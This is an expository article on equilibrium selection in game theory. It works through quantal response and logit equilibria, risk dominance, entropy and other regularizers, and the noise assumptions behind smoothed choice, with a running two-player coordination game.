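# Equilibrium Selection by Regularization: Quantal Response and Logit Equilibria

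## Games with several equilibria and the idea of smoothing

In game theory, equilibrium selection deals with games that have more than one Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In many games, several profiles satisfy this stability condition.

One way to choose among several equilibria is to smooth the players' decisions, so that each player takes better actions more often and worse ones less often, rather than always taking the action with the highest expected payoff. The analyst finds the equilibrium of this smoothed game, then follows it while gradually removing the smoothing. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, gave the idea its best-known form. They called the equilibrium of the smoothed game a quantal response equilibrium and showed that its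 logit version leads to a single Nash equilibrium in generic games, meaning all games except those whose payoffs coincide in some exact way. It is harder to determine which equilibrium this is and how much it depends on the kind of smoothing.

### The running game

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time and independently. In the running game two players each choose X or Y. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

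| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 20, 19 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 0, 0 | 60, 1 |

Both players want to match, since a mismatch gives them nothing, but player 1 prefers to match on Y and player 2 on X. Player 2 gains very little from a match on Y, while player 1 gains a fair amount from either match.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Write x for the probability that player 1 plays X, and y for the probability that player 2 does. A player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, so player 1 expects 20y from X and 60(1 − y) from Y. A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. Player 1's best reply is X when y is above 3/4 and Y when y is below it. At exactly 3/4, both actions have an expected payoff of 15, so any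 mixture is a best reply. Player 2 expects 19x from X and 1 − x from Y, so player 2's best reply is X when x is above 1/20, Y when x is below it, and any mixture when they are equal.

In a Nash equilibrium every strategy is a best reply to the others. Both players choosing X is one equilibrium, and both choosing Y is another. In a third, mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays X with probability 1/20 and player 2 plays X with probability 3/4, so each is indifferent between the two actions and has no reason to change. The players then choose different actions 72.5% of the time, and each does worse than at the pure equilibrium they like less. Player 1's expected payoff is 15 instead of 20, and player 2's is 0.95 instead of 1.

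Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Games commonly have several. A generic game with k ≥ 1 pure-strategy equilibria has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in total, a result that van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, credits to Gul and colleagues. The running game has two pure equilibria and three in total, the minimum for k = 2.

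### Why several equilibria are a problem

How much trouble multiple equilibria cause depends on why one expects equilibrium play. The classic argument, as van Damme sets it out, starts from an imagined theory of rational play that every player knows. If the theory recommends one strategy to each player, the recommendations must form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player would have a reason to depart from them. The argument therefore requires a single recommendation. In his foreword to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book on equilibrium selection, Robert Aumann argued that equilibrium makes sense only if each player knows what the others are playing, and that players whose theory recommends several equilibria do not know this. Zhang (2012) quotes the passage at the start of *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*. When players do not know what the others are playing,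 as Aumann described in a paper on correlated equilibrium, player 1 plays their part in the equilibrium only because they expect player 2 to do the same, and player 2 reasons likewise about player 1, which many people will consider plainly circular.

The running game has one equilibrium at X and another at Y, since at each of them the players' choices are best responses to each other. If player 1 aims for the equilibrium with a payoff of 60 and player 2 for the one with a payoff of 19, both get zero.

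Nash suggested that players could also reach an equilibrium by repeating a game and learning as they go, without much foresight. Having several equilibria is less of a problem under this interpretation, since past play can settle which one a group is in, but an outsider who does not know the past still cannot predict it.

Much of the theoretical work on Nash equilibrium concerns refinement, which adds requirements to the definition to rule out some equilibria. The typical target is an equilibrium that rests on an empty threat. For example, a firm stays out of a market because the incumbent threatens a price war, even though the war would hurt the incumbent if the firm did enter. Selection means picking one equilibrium from those that remain, and refinement cannot do this when several are strict. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by any deviation. Van Damme points out that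 strict equilibria pass every refinement test in the survey, and many games have more than one. The running game has two. A lone deviator loses 20 or 19 when both players choose X, and 60 or 1 when both choose Y.

### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten sought a theory that would pick one equilibrium in every game, regardless of its setting. They compared equilibria by two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for every player, so it cannot choose between the pure equilibria in the running example, which the players rank in opposite orders. Risk dominance compares the losses from deviating. In a two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the pure equilibrium with the larger product of the amounts each player would lose by deviating from it alone. The product is 20 × 19 = 380 for X and 60 × 1 = 60 for Y, so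 X is risk-dominant.

Comparing the products is equivalent to comparing how confident the players need to be in each other. Player 1 should play X only if player 2 is at least 75% likely to play it, while player 2 needs only 5% confidence in player 1. These add up to 80%. For Y the corresponding figures are 25% and 95%, which add up to 120%, and the equilibrium with the smaller sum always has the larger product. The same comparison can be made geometrically by treating every pair (x, y) as a point in a square of area one. X is the best reply for both players in a rectangle that covers 19/80 of the square, and Y in one that covers 3/80.

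Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from axioms. The axioms require that, for any two strict equilibria, either one dominates or they tie. They must tie in a symmetric game where each player prefers a different one. An equilibrium that dominates or ties must dominate after a change that makes it more attractive to some player. Two games with the same best replies must give the same result. This last axiom matters most for smoothing. Best replies in the running game depend only on the thresholds 1/20 and 3/4, so multiplying all of player 1's payoffs by a thousand changes neither the best replies nor the risk-dominant equilibrium. But it could easily change the behaviour of a player who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so there is no obvious reason to expect a method built on smoothed replies to satisfy the axiom.

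Risk dominance and payoff dominance can also conflict. In van Damme's version of the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both choose an ambitious action and 2 each if both choose a safe one. If their choices differ, the ambitious player gets 0 and the safe one gets 3. A player who deviates alone loses 1 at the ambitious equilibrium and 2 at the safe one. The safe equilibrium is risk-dominant because the product of the two players' losses is 4 there and 1 at the ambitious equilibrium, even though both players would be better off at the ambitious one. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in such cases, for reasons that van Damme did not find fully convincing.

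Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance in another way in 1993, by assuming that players observe the game's payoffs with a slight error. Suppose the safe action in the stag hunt pays s against a safe opponent and s + 1 against an ambitious one. If s is below 0, the ambitious action is better whatever the other player does, and if s is above 3, the safe action is. A player who observes a value just above 0 knows that the opponent may have observed one below 0 and will then choose the ambitious action. Repeating this reasoning from both ends extends the range of values for which each action is chosen, until the two ranges meet at s = 3/2. A player who observes that value considers the opponent equally likely to choose either action, so both of the player's own actions have an expected payoff of 2. The deviation losses at the two equilibria, 3 − s and s, are also equal at this value, so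 each player ends up choosing the risk-dominant action for the payoffs observed.

The players in that model still optimize exactly but have noisy information about the game, whereas smoothing adds noise to their choices.

### Jumps and smooth replies

Player 1's best reply in the running game changes abruptly at y = 3/4. At y = 0.749, X is worth 14.98 and Y is worth 15.06, so the best reply is to play Y with certainty. Just above 3/4, it is to play X with certainty. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe smoothing as a move from best responses to "better responses", in which every action keeps some probability and mistakes are rarer when they lose more payoff. With smoothing, player 1 would play X almost half the time at y = 0.749.

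In the diagram, the horizontal axis is y and the vertical axis is the probability that player 1 plays X. The # marks trace the best reply, and the o marks trace a smoothed reply.

```
1.0 |                              ###########
    |                              #
    |                              #
    |                              #       o o
    |                              #   o o
0.5 |                            o o o
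    |                        o o   #
    |                    o o       #
    |              o o o           #
    |  o o o o o o                 #
0.0 |o##############################
     0        1/4       1/2       3/4        1
```

The smoothed reply here is the logit response, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected payoff. The constant here is 0.05. A larger constant makes the curve steeper and closer to the step, and a constant of zero makes it a flat line at one half.

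A smoothed game has only one equilibrium if the players' reply curves are flat enough. An equilibrium is a point where the two curves cross, and curves with steep stretches can cross several times. Suppose the running game, smoothed with the constant 0.05, had two equilibria, and let d be the difference between player 1's probabilities of X in them. Player 2's smoothed reply never moves by more than a quarter of the change in x, so player 2's probabilities in the two equilibria differ by at most d/4. Player 1's smoothed reply never moves by more than the change in y, so player 1's probabilities also differ by at most d/4. Since that difference is d, d must be zero. Player 2's probabilities are then equal too, so the two equilibria are the same. In this equilibrium, player 1 plays X about 33% of the time and player 2 about 57%.

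Zhang uses the same shrinking argument to prove that, for any number of players and actions, there is exactly one equilibrium if the smoothing is heavy enough. When the smoothing is complete, every player gives each action the same probability. The proof requires the smoothed reply to have a bounded slope near a tie, as the logit response does. Zhang also constructs a reply rule that is infinitely steep there, and a simple coordination game played with that rule has three equilibria even when the smoothing is very heavy.

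### Following a path and breaking a tie

To select an equilibrium, the analyst starts with heavy smoothing, where there is only one, and follows it continuously as the smoothing declines. Looking only at very light smoothing would not select one, because the running example then has three equilibria again, one close to each of its Nash equilibria. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) uses a path of this kind as a practical method of computation, tracking logit equilibria to a Nash equilibrium in games with several moves.

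Smoothing has a different effect when the equilibria form a continuum. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a unit from player 2 if the sides match and loses a unit if they differ. Now let player 1 also have the option of sitting out, which gives both players zero. In equilibrium, player 2 shows heads half the time, and player 1 can sit out with any probability, as long as heads and tails are equally likely the rest of the time. All these equilibria are worth zero to both players, so even a tiny bonus for spreading probability over more actions breaks the tie, and player 1 ends up using each of the three options a third of the time. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran several standard algorithms on games of this type. R-NaD, which uses such a bonus, ended at or very near the most spread-out equilibrium in all six test games, while others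 often settled elsewhere.

No such tie exists between the equilibria of the running game, which are isolated points with very different payoffs. The outcome depends on the path of smoothed equilibria, which in turn depends on how the players' mistakes vary with the stakes. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that in games of this form the path need not end at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The methods select different equilibria in the running game, and even two forms of smoothing can lead to different selections.

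## Logit choice as random noise and as an entropy term

Economists call the rule behind a smoothed reply a quantal response function. Several different assumptions about the player lead to the most common one, the logit response. These assumptions are easiest to understand when the opponent's behaviour is fixed. If player 2 in the running game plays X half the time, player 1 expects a payoff of 10 from X and 30 from Y, and player 1's own choice does not affect these expected payoffs.

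For a player with n actions and expected payoffs u₁, …, uₙ, the logit response gives action i the probability

xᵢ = exp(λuᵢ) / [exp(λu₁) + … + exp(λuₙ)].

The constant λ is called the precision, and its inverse τ = 1/λ is called the temperature. The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula describes how often a system is in each of its states. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is λ times the difference between their payoffs, so in the example Y is exp(20λ) times as likely as X.

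| λ | τ | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 21.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 24.6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 29.6 |

### Logit from noisy payoffs

Suppose the player always takes the action that looks best, but sees the payoff of action i as uᵢ + τεᵢ. The disturbances εᵢ are drawn independently from the extreme-value distribution, where a draw falls below z with probability F(z) = exp(−exp(−z)). Its density is a skewed bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28. At τ = 20, the noise in each payoff has a standard deviation of about 26, which is more than the payoff difference of 20 between X and Y.

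The player chooses action i if εⱼ is below εᵢ + λ(uᵢ − uⱼ) for every other action j. Suppose εᵢ equals z. Because the disturbances are independent, the probability that all the others are low enough is a product of values of F, which simplifies to

exp(−e⁻ᶻ × the sum of exp(λ(uⱼ − uᵢ)) over the other actions).

The density of εᵢ at z is e⁻ᶻ exp(−e⁻ᶻ). Multiplying it by the probability that action i has the highest noisy payoff when εᵢ = z gives e⁻ᶻ exp(−Se⁻ᶻ), where S is the sum of exp(λ(uⱼ − uᵢ)) over all actions, including i, whose term is 1. Substituting t = e⁻ᶻ turns the integral over z into the integral of exp(−St) over t from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λuᵢ) gives the logit formula.

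The extreme-value distribution has a mean of about 0.58. Subtracting this from every disturbance makes the noise average zero without changing any choice, since every action's noisy payoff falls by the same amount. Other noise distributions lead to other choice rules, such as the probit response for normally distributed noise, which has no simple formula.

### Logit from an entropy term

The second derivation has no noise in it. The player chooses the probabilities directly and values both a high expected payoff and a spread-out strategy. Shannon entropy, −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, measures the spread. It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. The player maximizes

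Σ xᵢuᵢ − τ Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. With a multiplier μ for this constraint, the Lagrangian is

L = Σ xᵢuᵢ − τ Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ − μ(Σ xᵢ − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to xᵢ to zero gives uᵢ − τ(ln xᵢ + 1) − μ = 0, and hence

xᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) × exp(−1 − μ/τ).

The second factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to one, this factor must equal one over the sum of the exponentials, which gives the logit formula again. The solution is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave. No probability is zero at the maximum, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so a small increase from zero always raises the objective.

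At τ = 20, the logit mixture in the example has an expected payoff of 24.6 and an entropy of 0.58, so the objective is 24.6 + 20 × 0.58, or about 36.3. Choosing Y for certain gives 30, and an even mixture gives 20 + 20 ln 2, or about 33.9. In general, the maximum of the objective is τ ln Σ exp(uᵢ/τ). When the noise in the first derivation has a mean of zero, this is also the average payoff, including noise, of a player who picks the option with the highest noisy payoff.

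### Other regularizers

The second approach also works with functions other than entropy. The player then maximizes ⟨x, u⟩ − τh(x), where ⟨x, u⟩ is the expected payoff Σ xᵢuᵢ and h is the chosen function. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, call h a regularizer if it is continuous and strictly convex on the set of mixed strategies. Strict convexity guarantees a single best mixture for any payoffs. The derivative of the maximum value with respect to uᵢ is the optimal xᵢ, so the maximum value, as a function of the payoffs, determines the whole choice rule. For example, if the player uses an action 30% of the time and its payoff rises by a tiny amount, the maximum rises by 30% of that amount.

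In the table below, c is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it differs from row to row. The last column applies each rule to payoffs of 10 for X and 30 for Y with τ = 20.

| Regularizer h(x) | Choice rule | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy: Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ | Logit: xᵢ proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ) | 26.9% |
| Relative entropy to a reference strategy r: Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/rᵢ) | Tilted logit: xᵢ proportional to rᵢ exp(uᵢ/τ) | 52.5% if r puts 3/4 on X |
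| Quadratic: ½ Σ xᵢ² | xᵢ = uᵢ/τ − c, or zero if that is negative | 0% |
| Logarithmic (Harsanyi, 1973): −Σ ln xᵢ | xᵢ = τ/(c − uᵢ), with c above every payoff | 38.2% |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, 0 < q < 1: (1 − Σ xᵢ^q)/(1 − q) | xᵢ = [τq/((1 − q)(c − uᵢ))]^(1/(1 − q)) | 22.0% for q = 1/2 |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, q > 1: (Σ xᵢ^q − 1)/(q − 1) | xᵢ = [(q − 1)(uᵢ − c)/(τq)]^(1/(q − 1)), or zero if uᵢ is below c | 25.0% for q = 2 |

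Relative entropy measures how far a strategy is from the reference strategy, such as a habit or an earlier strategy. Here the habit is strong enough that the player still chooses X slightly more often than Y, although X is worth 20 less. With a uniform reference strategy, the rule reduces to the ordinary logit rule.

The quadratic rule divides each payoff by τ and picks the mixed strategy closest to the resulting vector in Euclidean distance. This is a projection onto the simplex, the set of all mixed strategies. For any two actions played with positive probability, the difference between their probabilities is the difference between their payoffs divided by τ. With two actions, the worse one gets zero probability when its payoff is at least τ lower, as X's is here.

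Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study regularizers that sum a penalty on each action's probability. They call a penalty steep if its slope goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. A steep penalty gives every action positive probability. Shannon entropy and the logarithmic term are steep, while the quadratic term is not. The Tsallis family, which comes from statistical physics, is steep when its parameter q is below 1, approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1, and allows zero probabilities when q is above 1. At q = 2 it equals twice the quadratic term, up to a constant.

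The same τ has a different effect under each rule, so the last column does not show which rule smooths most. For a small payoff difference d between two actions, the better action's probability exceeds one half by about d/(4τ) under logit, d/(2τ) under the quadratic rule and d/(8τ) under the logarithmic rule. The three rules are therefore equally sensitive to small differences when τ is 20, 40 and 10 respectively. With these values, they give X similar probabilities in the example: 27%, 25% and 29%. The rules differ more when payoff differences are large. If the worse action's payoff is 200 lower, a logit player chooses it about once in 22,000 times and a quadratic player never does. Under the logarithmic rule, for which Zhang gives a formula in the two-action case, the player still chooses it about once in 21 times.

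### From noise to a regularizer and back

Logit can be derived from either noise or a regularizer, and with two actions this is not a coincidence. Let G(d) be the probability that a player with noisy payoffs chooses Y when Y is worth d more than X. A player with a regularizer chooses the probability x of Y to maximize xd − V(x), where V includes the weight τ. This player sets the slope of V equal to d, so the two players behave identically if the slope of V is the inverse function of G. For extreme-value noise this inverse is τ ln(x/(1 − x)), and integrating it gives τ times the negative entropy. The same method works for Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors, and gives V(x) = −(τ/π) ln sin(πx).

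With more than two actions, a single function V must account for several payoff differences at once. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that such a V exists under fairly weak conditions. The noise must be added to the payoffs, and its distribution must not depend on them. The distribution must have a positive density everywhere, so that any combination of disturbances is possible, and the choice probabilities must vary smoothly with the payoffs. The disturbances may be correlated or follow different distributions. V is then strictly convex and infinitely steep at the edges of the set of mixed strategies, so it cannot be the quadratic term.

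The proof relies on the fact that a small rise in the payoff of action j takes probability away from action i only when the two were almost tied for first place. A small rise in the payoff of i takes probability away from j in the same cases, so the two effects are equal. This symmetry means that the choice probabilities are the derivatives of a single function W(u), the average value of the best noisy payoff. Hofbauer and Sandholm then obtain V(x) as the largest value of ⟨x, u⟩ − W(u) over all payoff lists u, which is the Legendre transform of W. For logit, W is the expression τ ln Σ exp(uᵢ/τ) from the entropy derivation.

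The converse is false. Harsanyi's logarithmic term meets all the requirements on V, yet with four or more actions no additive noise reproduces its choice probabilities. With additive noise, if the payoff of a third action k rises, k comes first in some of the cases where i and j were nearly tied for first. Fewer near-ties between i and j for first place remain, so a rise in the payoff of j must reduce the probability of i by less than before.

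Under the logarithmic rule, a rise in the payoff of j can take more probability from i when the payoff of k is higher. When the payoff of j rises slightly, j takes probability from the other actions in proportion to the squares of their probabilities. Suppose i, j and k each have a probability of 10% and a fourth action has 70%, so that nearly all of j's gain comes from the fourth action. A rise in the payoff of k reduces the fourth action's probability, and a larger share of j's gain then has to come from i. If the payoff of k rises by 3τ, the effect of j on i grows by about 6%. With only three actions, a rise in the payoff of k always reduces the effect of j on i, as noise requires, so the counterexample needs a fourth.

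Regularizers are therefore the more general of the two approaches for a fixed set of actions. Fudenberg and colleagues note that requiring the same cost function for every action in every set of options excludes some noise models, even some with independent and identically distributed disturbances, but still allows rules that no noise model can produce. Under that requirement, neither approach is more general than the other, and logit belongs to both.

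### Payoff differences and payoff units

Adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the player's choice probabilities under any of these rules. The differences between noisy payoffs stay the same, and ⟨x, u⟩ rises by the constant whatever the player does. A bonus that depends only on the opponent's action also has no effect. In the example, if player 1 received an extra 100 whenever player 2 played X, the expected payoff of both of player 1's actions would rise by 50, and player 1 would still play X 27% of the time.

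Multiplying all the payoffs by k does matter, because it is equivalent to dividing the temperature by k. Maximizing k⟨x, u⟩ − τh(x) is the same as maximizing ⟨x, u⟩ − (τ/k)h(x). If the payoffs of 10 and 30 are in dollars, a precision of 0.05 makes player 1 choose X 27% of the time. If the payoffs are converted to cents and the precision stays at 0.05, player 1 almost never chooses X. A precision therefore has no meaning without the units of payoff. Even if the units stay the same, a fixed precision implies that players make fewer mistakes when the stakes rise, which is an assumption about behaviour that could be wrong.

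In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on what other options are available. Each option then has a positive weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Weights exponential in payoffs give logit. If payoffs are positive, the weights can instead be the payoffs raised to the power λ. With λ = 1, a player facing payoffs of 10 and 30 chooses the first action 25% of the time. Doubling both payoffs doesn't change this probability, but adding 100 to both raises it to 46%. Under logit, doubling these payoffs would change the probability and adding 100 to both would not.

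Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that this power rule cannot come from additive noise or from a regularizer. Among rules that choose each action with probability proportional to an increasing, smooth function w of its payoff, only logit can come from either. The symmetry from the near-tie argument must also hold for regularizers, and for these rules it requires w′/w to be the same at every payoff, so w must be exponential.

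### Error, effort or private taste

Luce and other psychologists had perception in mind. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give the example of a subject who must say which of two lights is brighter. The subject rarely errs when one light is much brighter but is right only about half the time when they are almost equal. Here the disturbance is an error, and it can differ the next time the same person sees the same lights. Goeree and colleagues point out that in economics the disturbance may instead stand for differences between people in altruism, envy or attitudes to risk, which the analyst cannot observe. Harsanyi used disturbances of this second kind in 1973 to explain mixed strategies. Each player knows their own disturbed payoffs and chooses the best action given them, so the choice looks random only to the others.

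Another interpretation is that accuracy takes effort. In *Control Costs*, van Damme (1991) assumes that a player can reduce the probability of mistakes by being more careful, but that the extra care is costly. Selten suggested studying such games. Mattsson and Weibull (2002) also assume that the player weighs the probability of errors against the cost of avoiding them. In both cases the regularizer is the cost of control, and mistakes are rare when they are worth preventing. Robert Rosenthal's 1989 rule, in which choice probabilities rise linearly with expected payoffs, is closely related. Rosenthal presented it as a theory of bounded rationality, and it corresponds to the quadratic regularizer.

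Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, made the cost of control proportional to the reduction in entropy, so a player who makes no effort uses all actions equally often. Each player chooses a strategy and a distribution of errors, which occur with a small weight ε. To remove the smoothing, Stahl lets ε go to zero while the cost per unit of entropy reduction stays fixed, whereas the logit approach lets that unit cost go to zero. The limits, which Stahl calls entropic equilibria, always exist and are all trembling-hand perfect, meaning that each is a limit of equilibria of games with vanishingly small mistakes, for at least one way of adding those mistakes.

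Fudenberg and colleagues add a more cautious player, who is unsure of the actions' payoffs. This player imagines an opponent who adjusts the payoffs to do as much harm as possible, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The opponent adds the most to the payoffs of the actions the player is least likely to take, so the player mixes as a hedge. For logit, the adjustment to action i is −τ ln xᵢ. In the example at τ = 20, this is about 26.3 for X and 6.3 for Y. Both adjusted payoffs are then 36.3, so the player is willing to mix.

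Choice data from a fixed set of actions cannot distinguish between these interpretations, since they all lead to the same probabilities, but they imply different levels of well-being for the player. A player who chooses X 27% of the time by mistake gets 24.6 on average. Under Stahl's cost of control, the player gets the same 24.6 minus 2.2 for effort, which leaves 22.4. A player whose disturbances are real private tastes gets 36.3, more than the 30 from always choosing Y, because this player chooses X only when those tastes make it the better option.

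## Quantal response equilibrium and the limits on its noise

In a game, the expected payoffs that determine a player's logit response depend on the other players' choices, which are also noisy. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a profile in which every player's choice probabilities are the quantal response to the others' choice probabilities. Let p be a profile, u(p) the expected payoffs of all actions when the players follow p, and σ the quantal response function. Then p is a QRE if p = σ(u(p)), which means p is a fixed point of the map σ∘u. If all players use the logit response, the QRE is a logit equilibrium.

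In the running game, X is worth 80y − 60 more than Y to player 1, and 20x − 1 more than Y to player 2. A logit equilibrium is therefore a pair (x, y) that solves

x = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(80y − 60)))

y = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(20x − 1))).

These equations have no closed-form solution, but a computer solves them easily. Each pair in the table gives the two players' probabilities of X.

| λ | Logit equilibria (x, y) |
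|---|---|
| 0 | (50%, 50%) |
| 0.05 | (33%, 57%) |
| 0.2 | (1%, 46%), (23%, 68%), (97%, 98%) |
| 1 | (0%, 27%), (10%, 72%), (100%, 100%) |
| 10 | (0%, 0%), (6%, 75%), (100%, 100%) |

The players in a QRE make mistakes, but they have correct beliefs about how often the others do. In the first equilibrium at λ = 1, player 2 plays X 27% of the time, because a match on Y is worth only 1 to player 2. Player 1 takes this into account and still almost always plays Y, because its expected payoff is about 44, compared with about 5 for X.

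### Existence, uniqueness and Nash limits

A QRE exists whenever the response function is continuous. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the profile, so σ(u(p)) is then a continuous map from the set of mixed-strategy profiles to itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex, so the map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. A simpler version of the argument is enough for the running game. Let g(x) be player 1's reply to player 2's reply to x. Since g is continuous, with g(0) above 0 and g(1) below 1, its graph must cross the diagonal, and every crossing is a logit equilibrium.

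Without continuity, an equilibrium may not exist. In Zhang's example, a zero-sum game, player 1 pays player 2 one unit if both choose their first action, two units if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Each player mixes evenly if λ times the payoff difference between their actions is below 1, and otherwise chooses the better action for certain. When λ is below 2, the only QRE is for both players to mix evenly. When λ is 2 or more, the players no longer respond to even mixing by mixing evenly, and at every pure profile one of them would switch, so there is no QRE.

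At low precision, the reply curves are flat enough for the equilibrium to be unique. The logit curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)) has a slope of at most 1/4, so in the running game one round of replies multiplies the distance between two values of x by at most 20λ × 5λ = 100λ². If λ is below 0.1, this factor is below 1, so the round of replies is a contraction. By Banach's theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated replies converge to it from any starting point.

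At higher precision, the number of equilibria depends on the response function. Suppose each player chooses the first action with probability 1/2 plus λ times its payoff advantage, bounded between 0 and 1. Zhang applies this rule to a coordination game that pays (1/3, 2/3) if both players choose their first action and (2/3, 1/3) if both choose their second. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose their first action. At λ = 1, player 1's response is x = y − 1/6 and player 2's is y = x + 1/6. These equations describe the same line, so the game has infinitely many QRE.

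As λ grows without limit, logit equilibria can converge only to Nash equilibria. If a sequence of logit equilibria with λ going to infinity converged to a profile p* that was not a Nash equilibrium, some player would use an action j with positive probability in p* although another action k had a higher expected payoff. By continuity, k would also be better than j by at least some fixed δ > 0 in all equilibria late enough in the sequence. The logit formula would then make j at most exp(−λδ) times as likely as k. This factor goes to zero, so j would have probability zero in p*, a contradiction. Every sequence of profiles has a convergent subsequence, so at least one Nash equilibrium is such a limit.

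Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gains nothing. In a logit equilibrium, each player's opponent chooses A with positive probability, so A is the better action and each player chooses it more than half the time. Therefore, no sequence of logit equilibria can converge to both players choosing B.

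### Why a QRE is usually not a Nash equilibrium

No logit equilibrium of the running game is a Nash equilibrium at any finite λ. Logit players choose both actions with positive probability, which rules out the two pure equilibria. The mixed equilibrium makes both players indifferent, but an indifferent logit player chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the equilibrium requires probabilities of 1/20 and 3/4.

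The two concepts also predict different reactions to a change in payoffs. Goeree and colleagues use a version of matching pennies in which one of player 1's payoffs, here called a, can vary:

| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Up | a, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 plays Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

For any a above −1, the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Player 1's mixture has to make player 2 indifferent, so it depends only on player 2's payoffs, and player 1 plays Up half the time whatever the value of a. Player 2 plays Left with probability 2/(a + 3). A rise in a therefore changes player 2's behaviour and not player 1's, even though a affects only player 1's payoff.

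| a | Up, Nash | Left, Nash | Up, logit with λ = 1 | Left, logit with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 43% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 17% | 76% | 26% |

In the logit equilibrium, player 1 plays Up more often as its payoff rises. The same holds for any response rule, logit or not, under which both players choose an action more often as its payoff advantage grows. Player 2 then plays Left less often the more player 1 plays Up, while player 1 plays Up more often the more player 2 plays Left. Player 2's response curve therefore falls and player 1's rises, so they cross once. A higher a makes player 1 more likely to play Up for any given behaviour of player 2, which moves the crossing point along player 2's curve towards more Up and less Left. Laboratory subjects also show this own-payoff effect.

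### Noise that can explain any behaviour

The general definition of QRE assumes much less about the noise than the logit response does. The disturbances must have mean zero and be independent between players, but one player's disturbances may be correlated or follow different distributions for different actions. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that in any single normal-form game, this definition rules out no profile that gives every action positive probability, because they can construct noise that makes the profile a QRE.

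The right disturbances can turn even an absurd profile of the running game into a QRE. Suppose player 1 plays X 90% of the time and player 2 plays Y 90% of the time, so that they miss each other 82% of the time. Player 1 expects 2 from X and 54 from Y, and so usually chooses an action that is worse by 52. This is player 1's quantal response if the payoff of Y has no disturbance and the payoff of X has a disturbance of +60 with probability 0.9 and −540 with probability 0.1, which has mean 54 − 54 = 0. With the favourable disturbance, X appears to be worth 62, more than the 54 from Y, so player 1 chooses X exactly 90% of the time. For player 2, X is worth 17.1 and Y only 0.1. A disturbance to Y of +20 with probability 0.9 and −180 with probability 0.1 makes player 2 choose Y 90% of the time.

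The same recipe works for any payoff gap and any target probability. The favourable disturbance must be larger than the gap, and the unfavourable one must be large enough to make the mean zero. Haile and colleagues noted that mixtures of normal distributions can replace the two-point distributions if the noise must have a density.

In this construction the disturbances are independent but have different distributions. Another construction uses dependent disturbances with the same distribution. Player 1's disturbance to Y is uniform between −300 and 300. The disturbance to X equals the disturbance to Y plus 60, minus 600 if the sum is above 300, so it is also uniform between −300 and 300. It is 60 higher than the disturbance to Y in 90% of cases, which is enough to overcome the gap of 52, and 540 lower in the other 10%.

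A good fit in one game is therefore evidence for QRE only to the extent that the noise assumptions could have produced a bad one. Haile and colleagues did not regard this as a reason to reject QRE. Almost all applications assume independent and identically distributed disturbances, usually logit, which restricts behaviour. In a 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues called the critique irrelevant for that reason.

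Assuming identical, independent noise restricts the predictions of quantal response equilibrium more in some games than in others. Haile and colleagues point to a zero-sum game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper with three actions per player. Above a certain precision λ, the logit equilibria give one action of each player almost no probability. Only the split between the other two actions remains to be fitted, and varying λ produces nearly any split in which the Nash action gets at least half. There are also reasons to doubt the assumption itself, since larger payoffs may come with larger errors, and similar actions may have similar errors.

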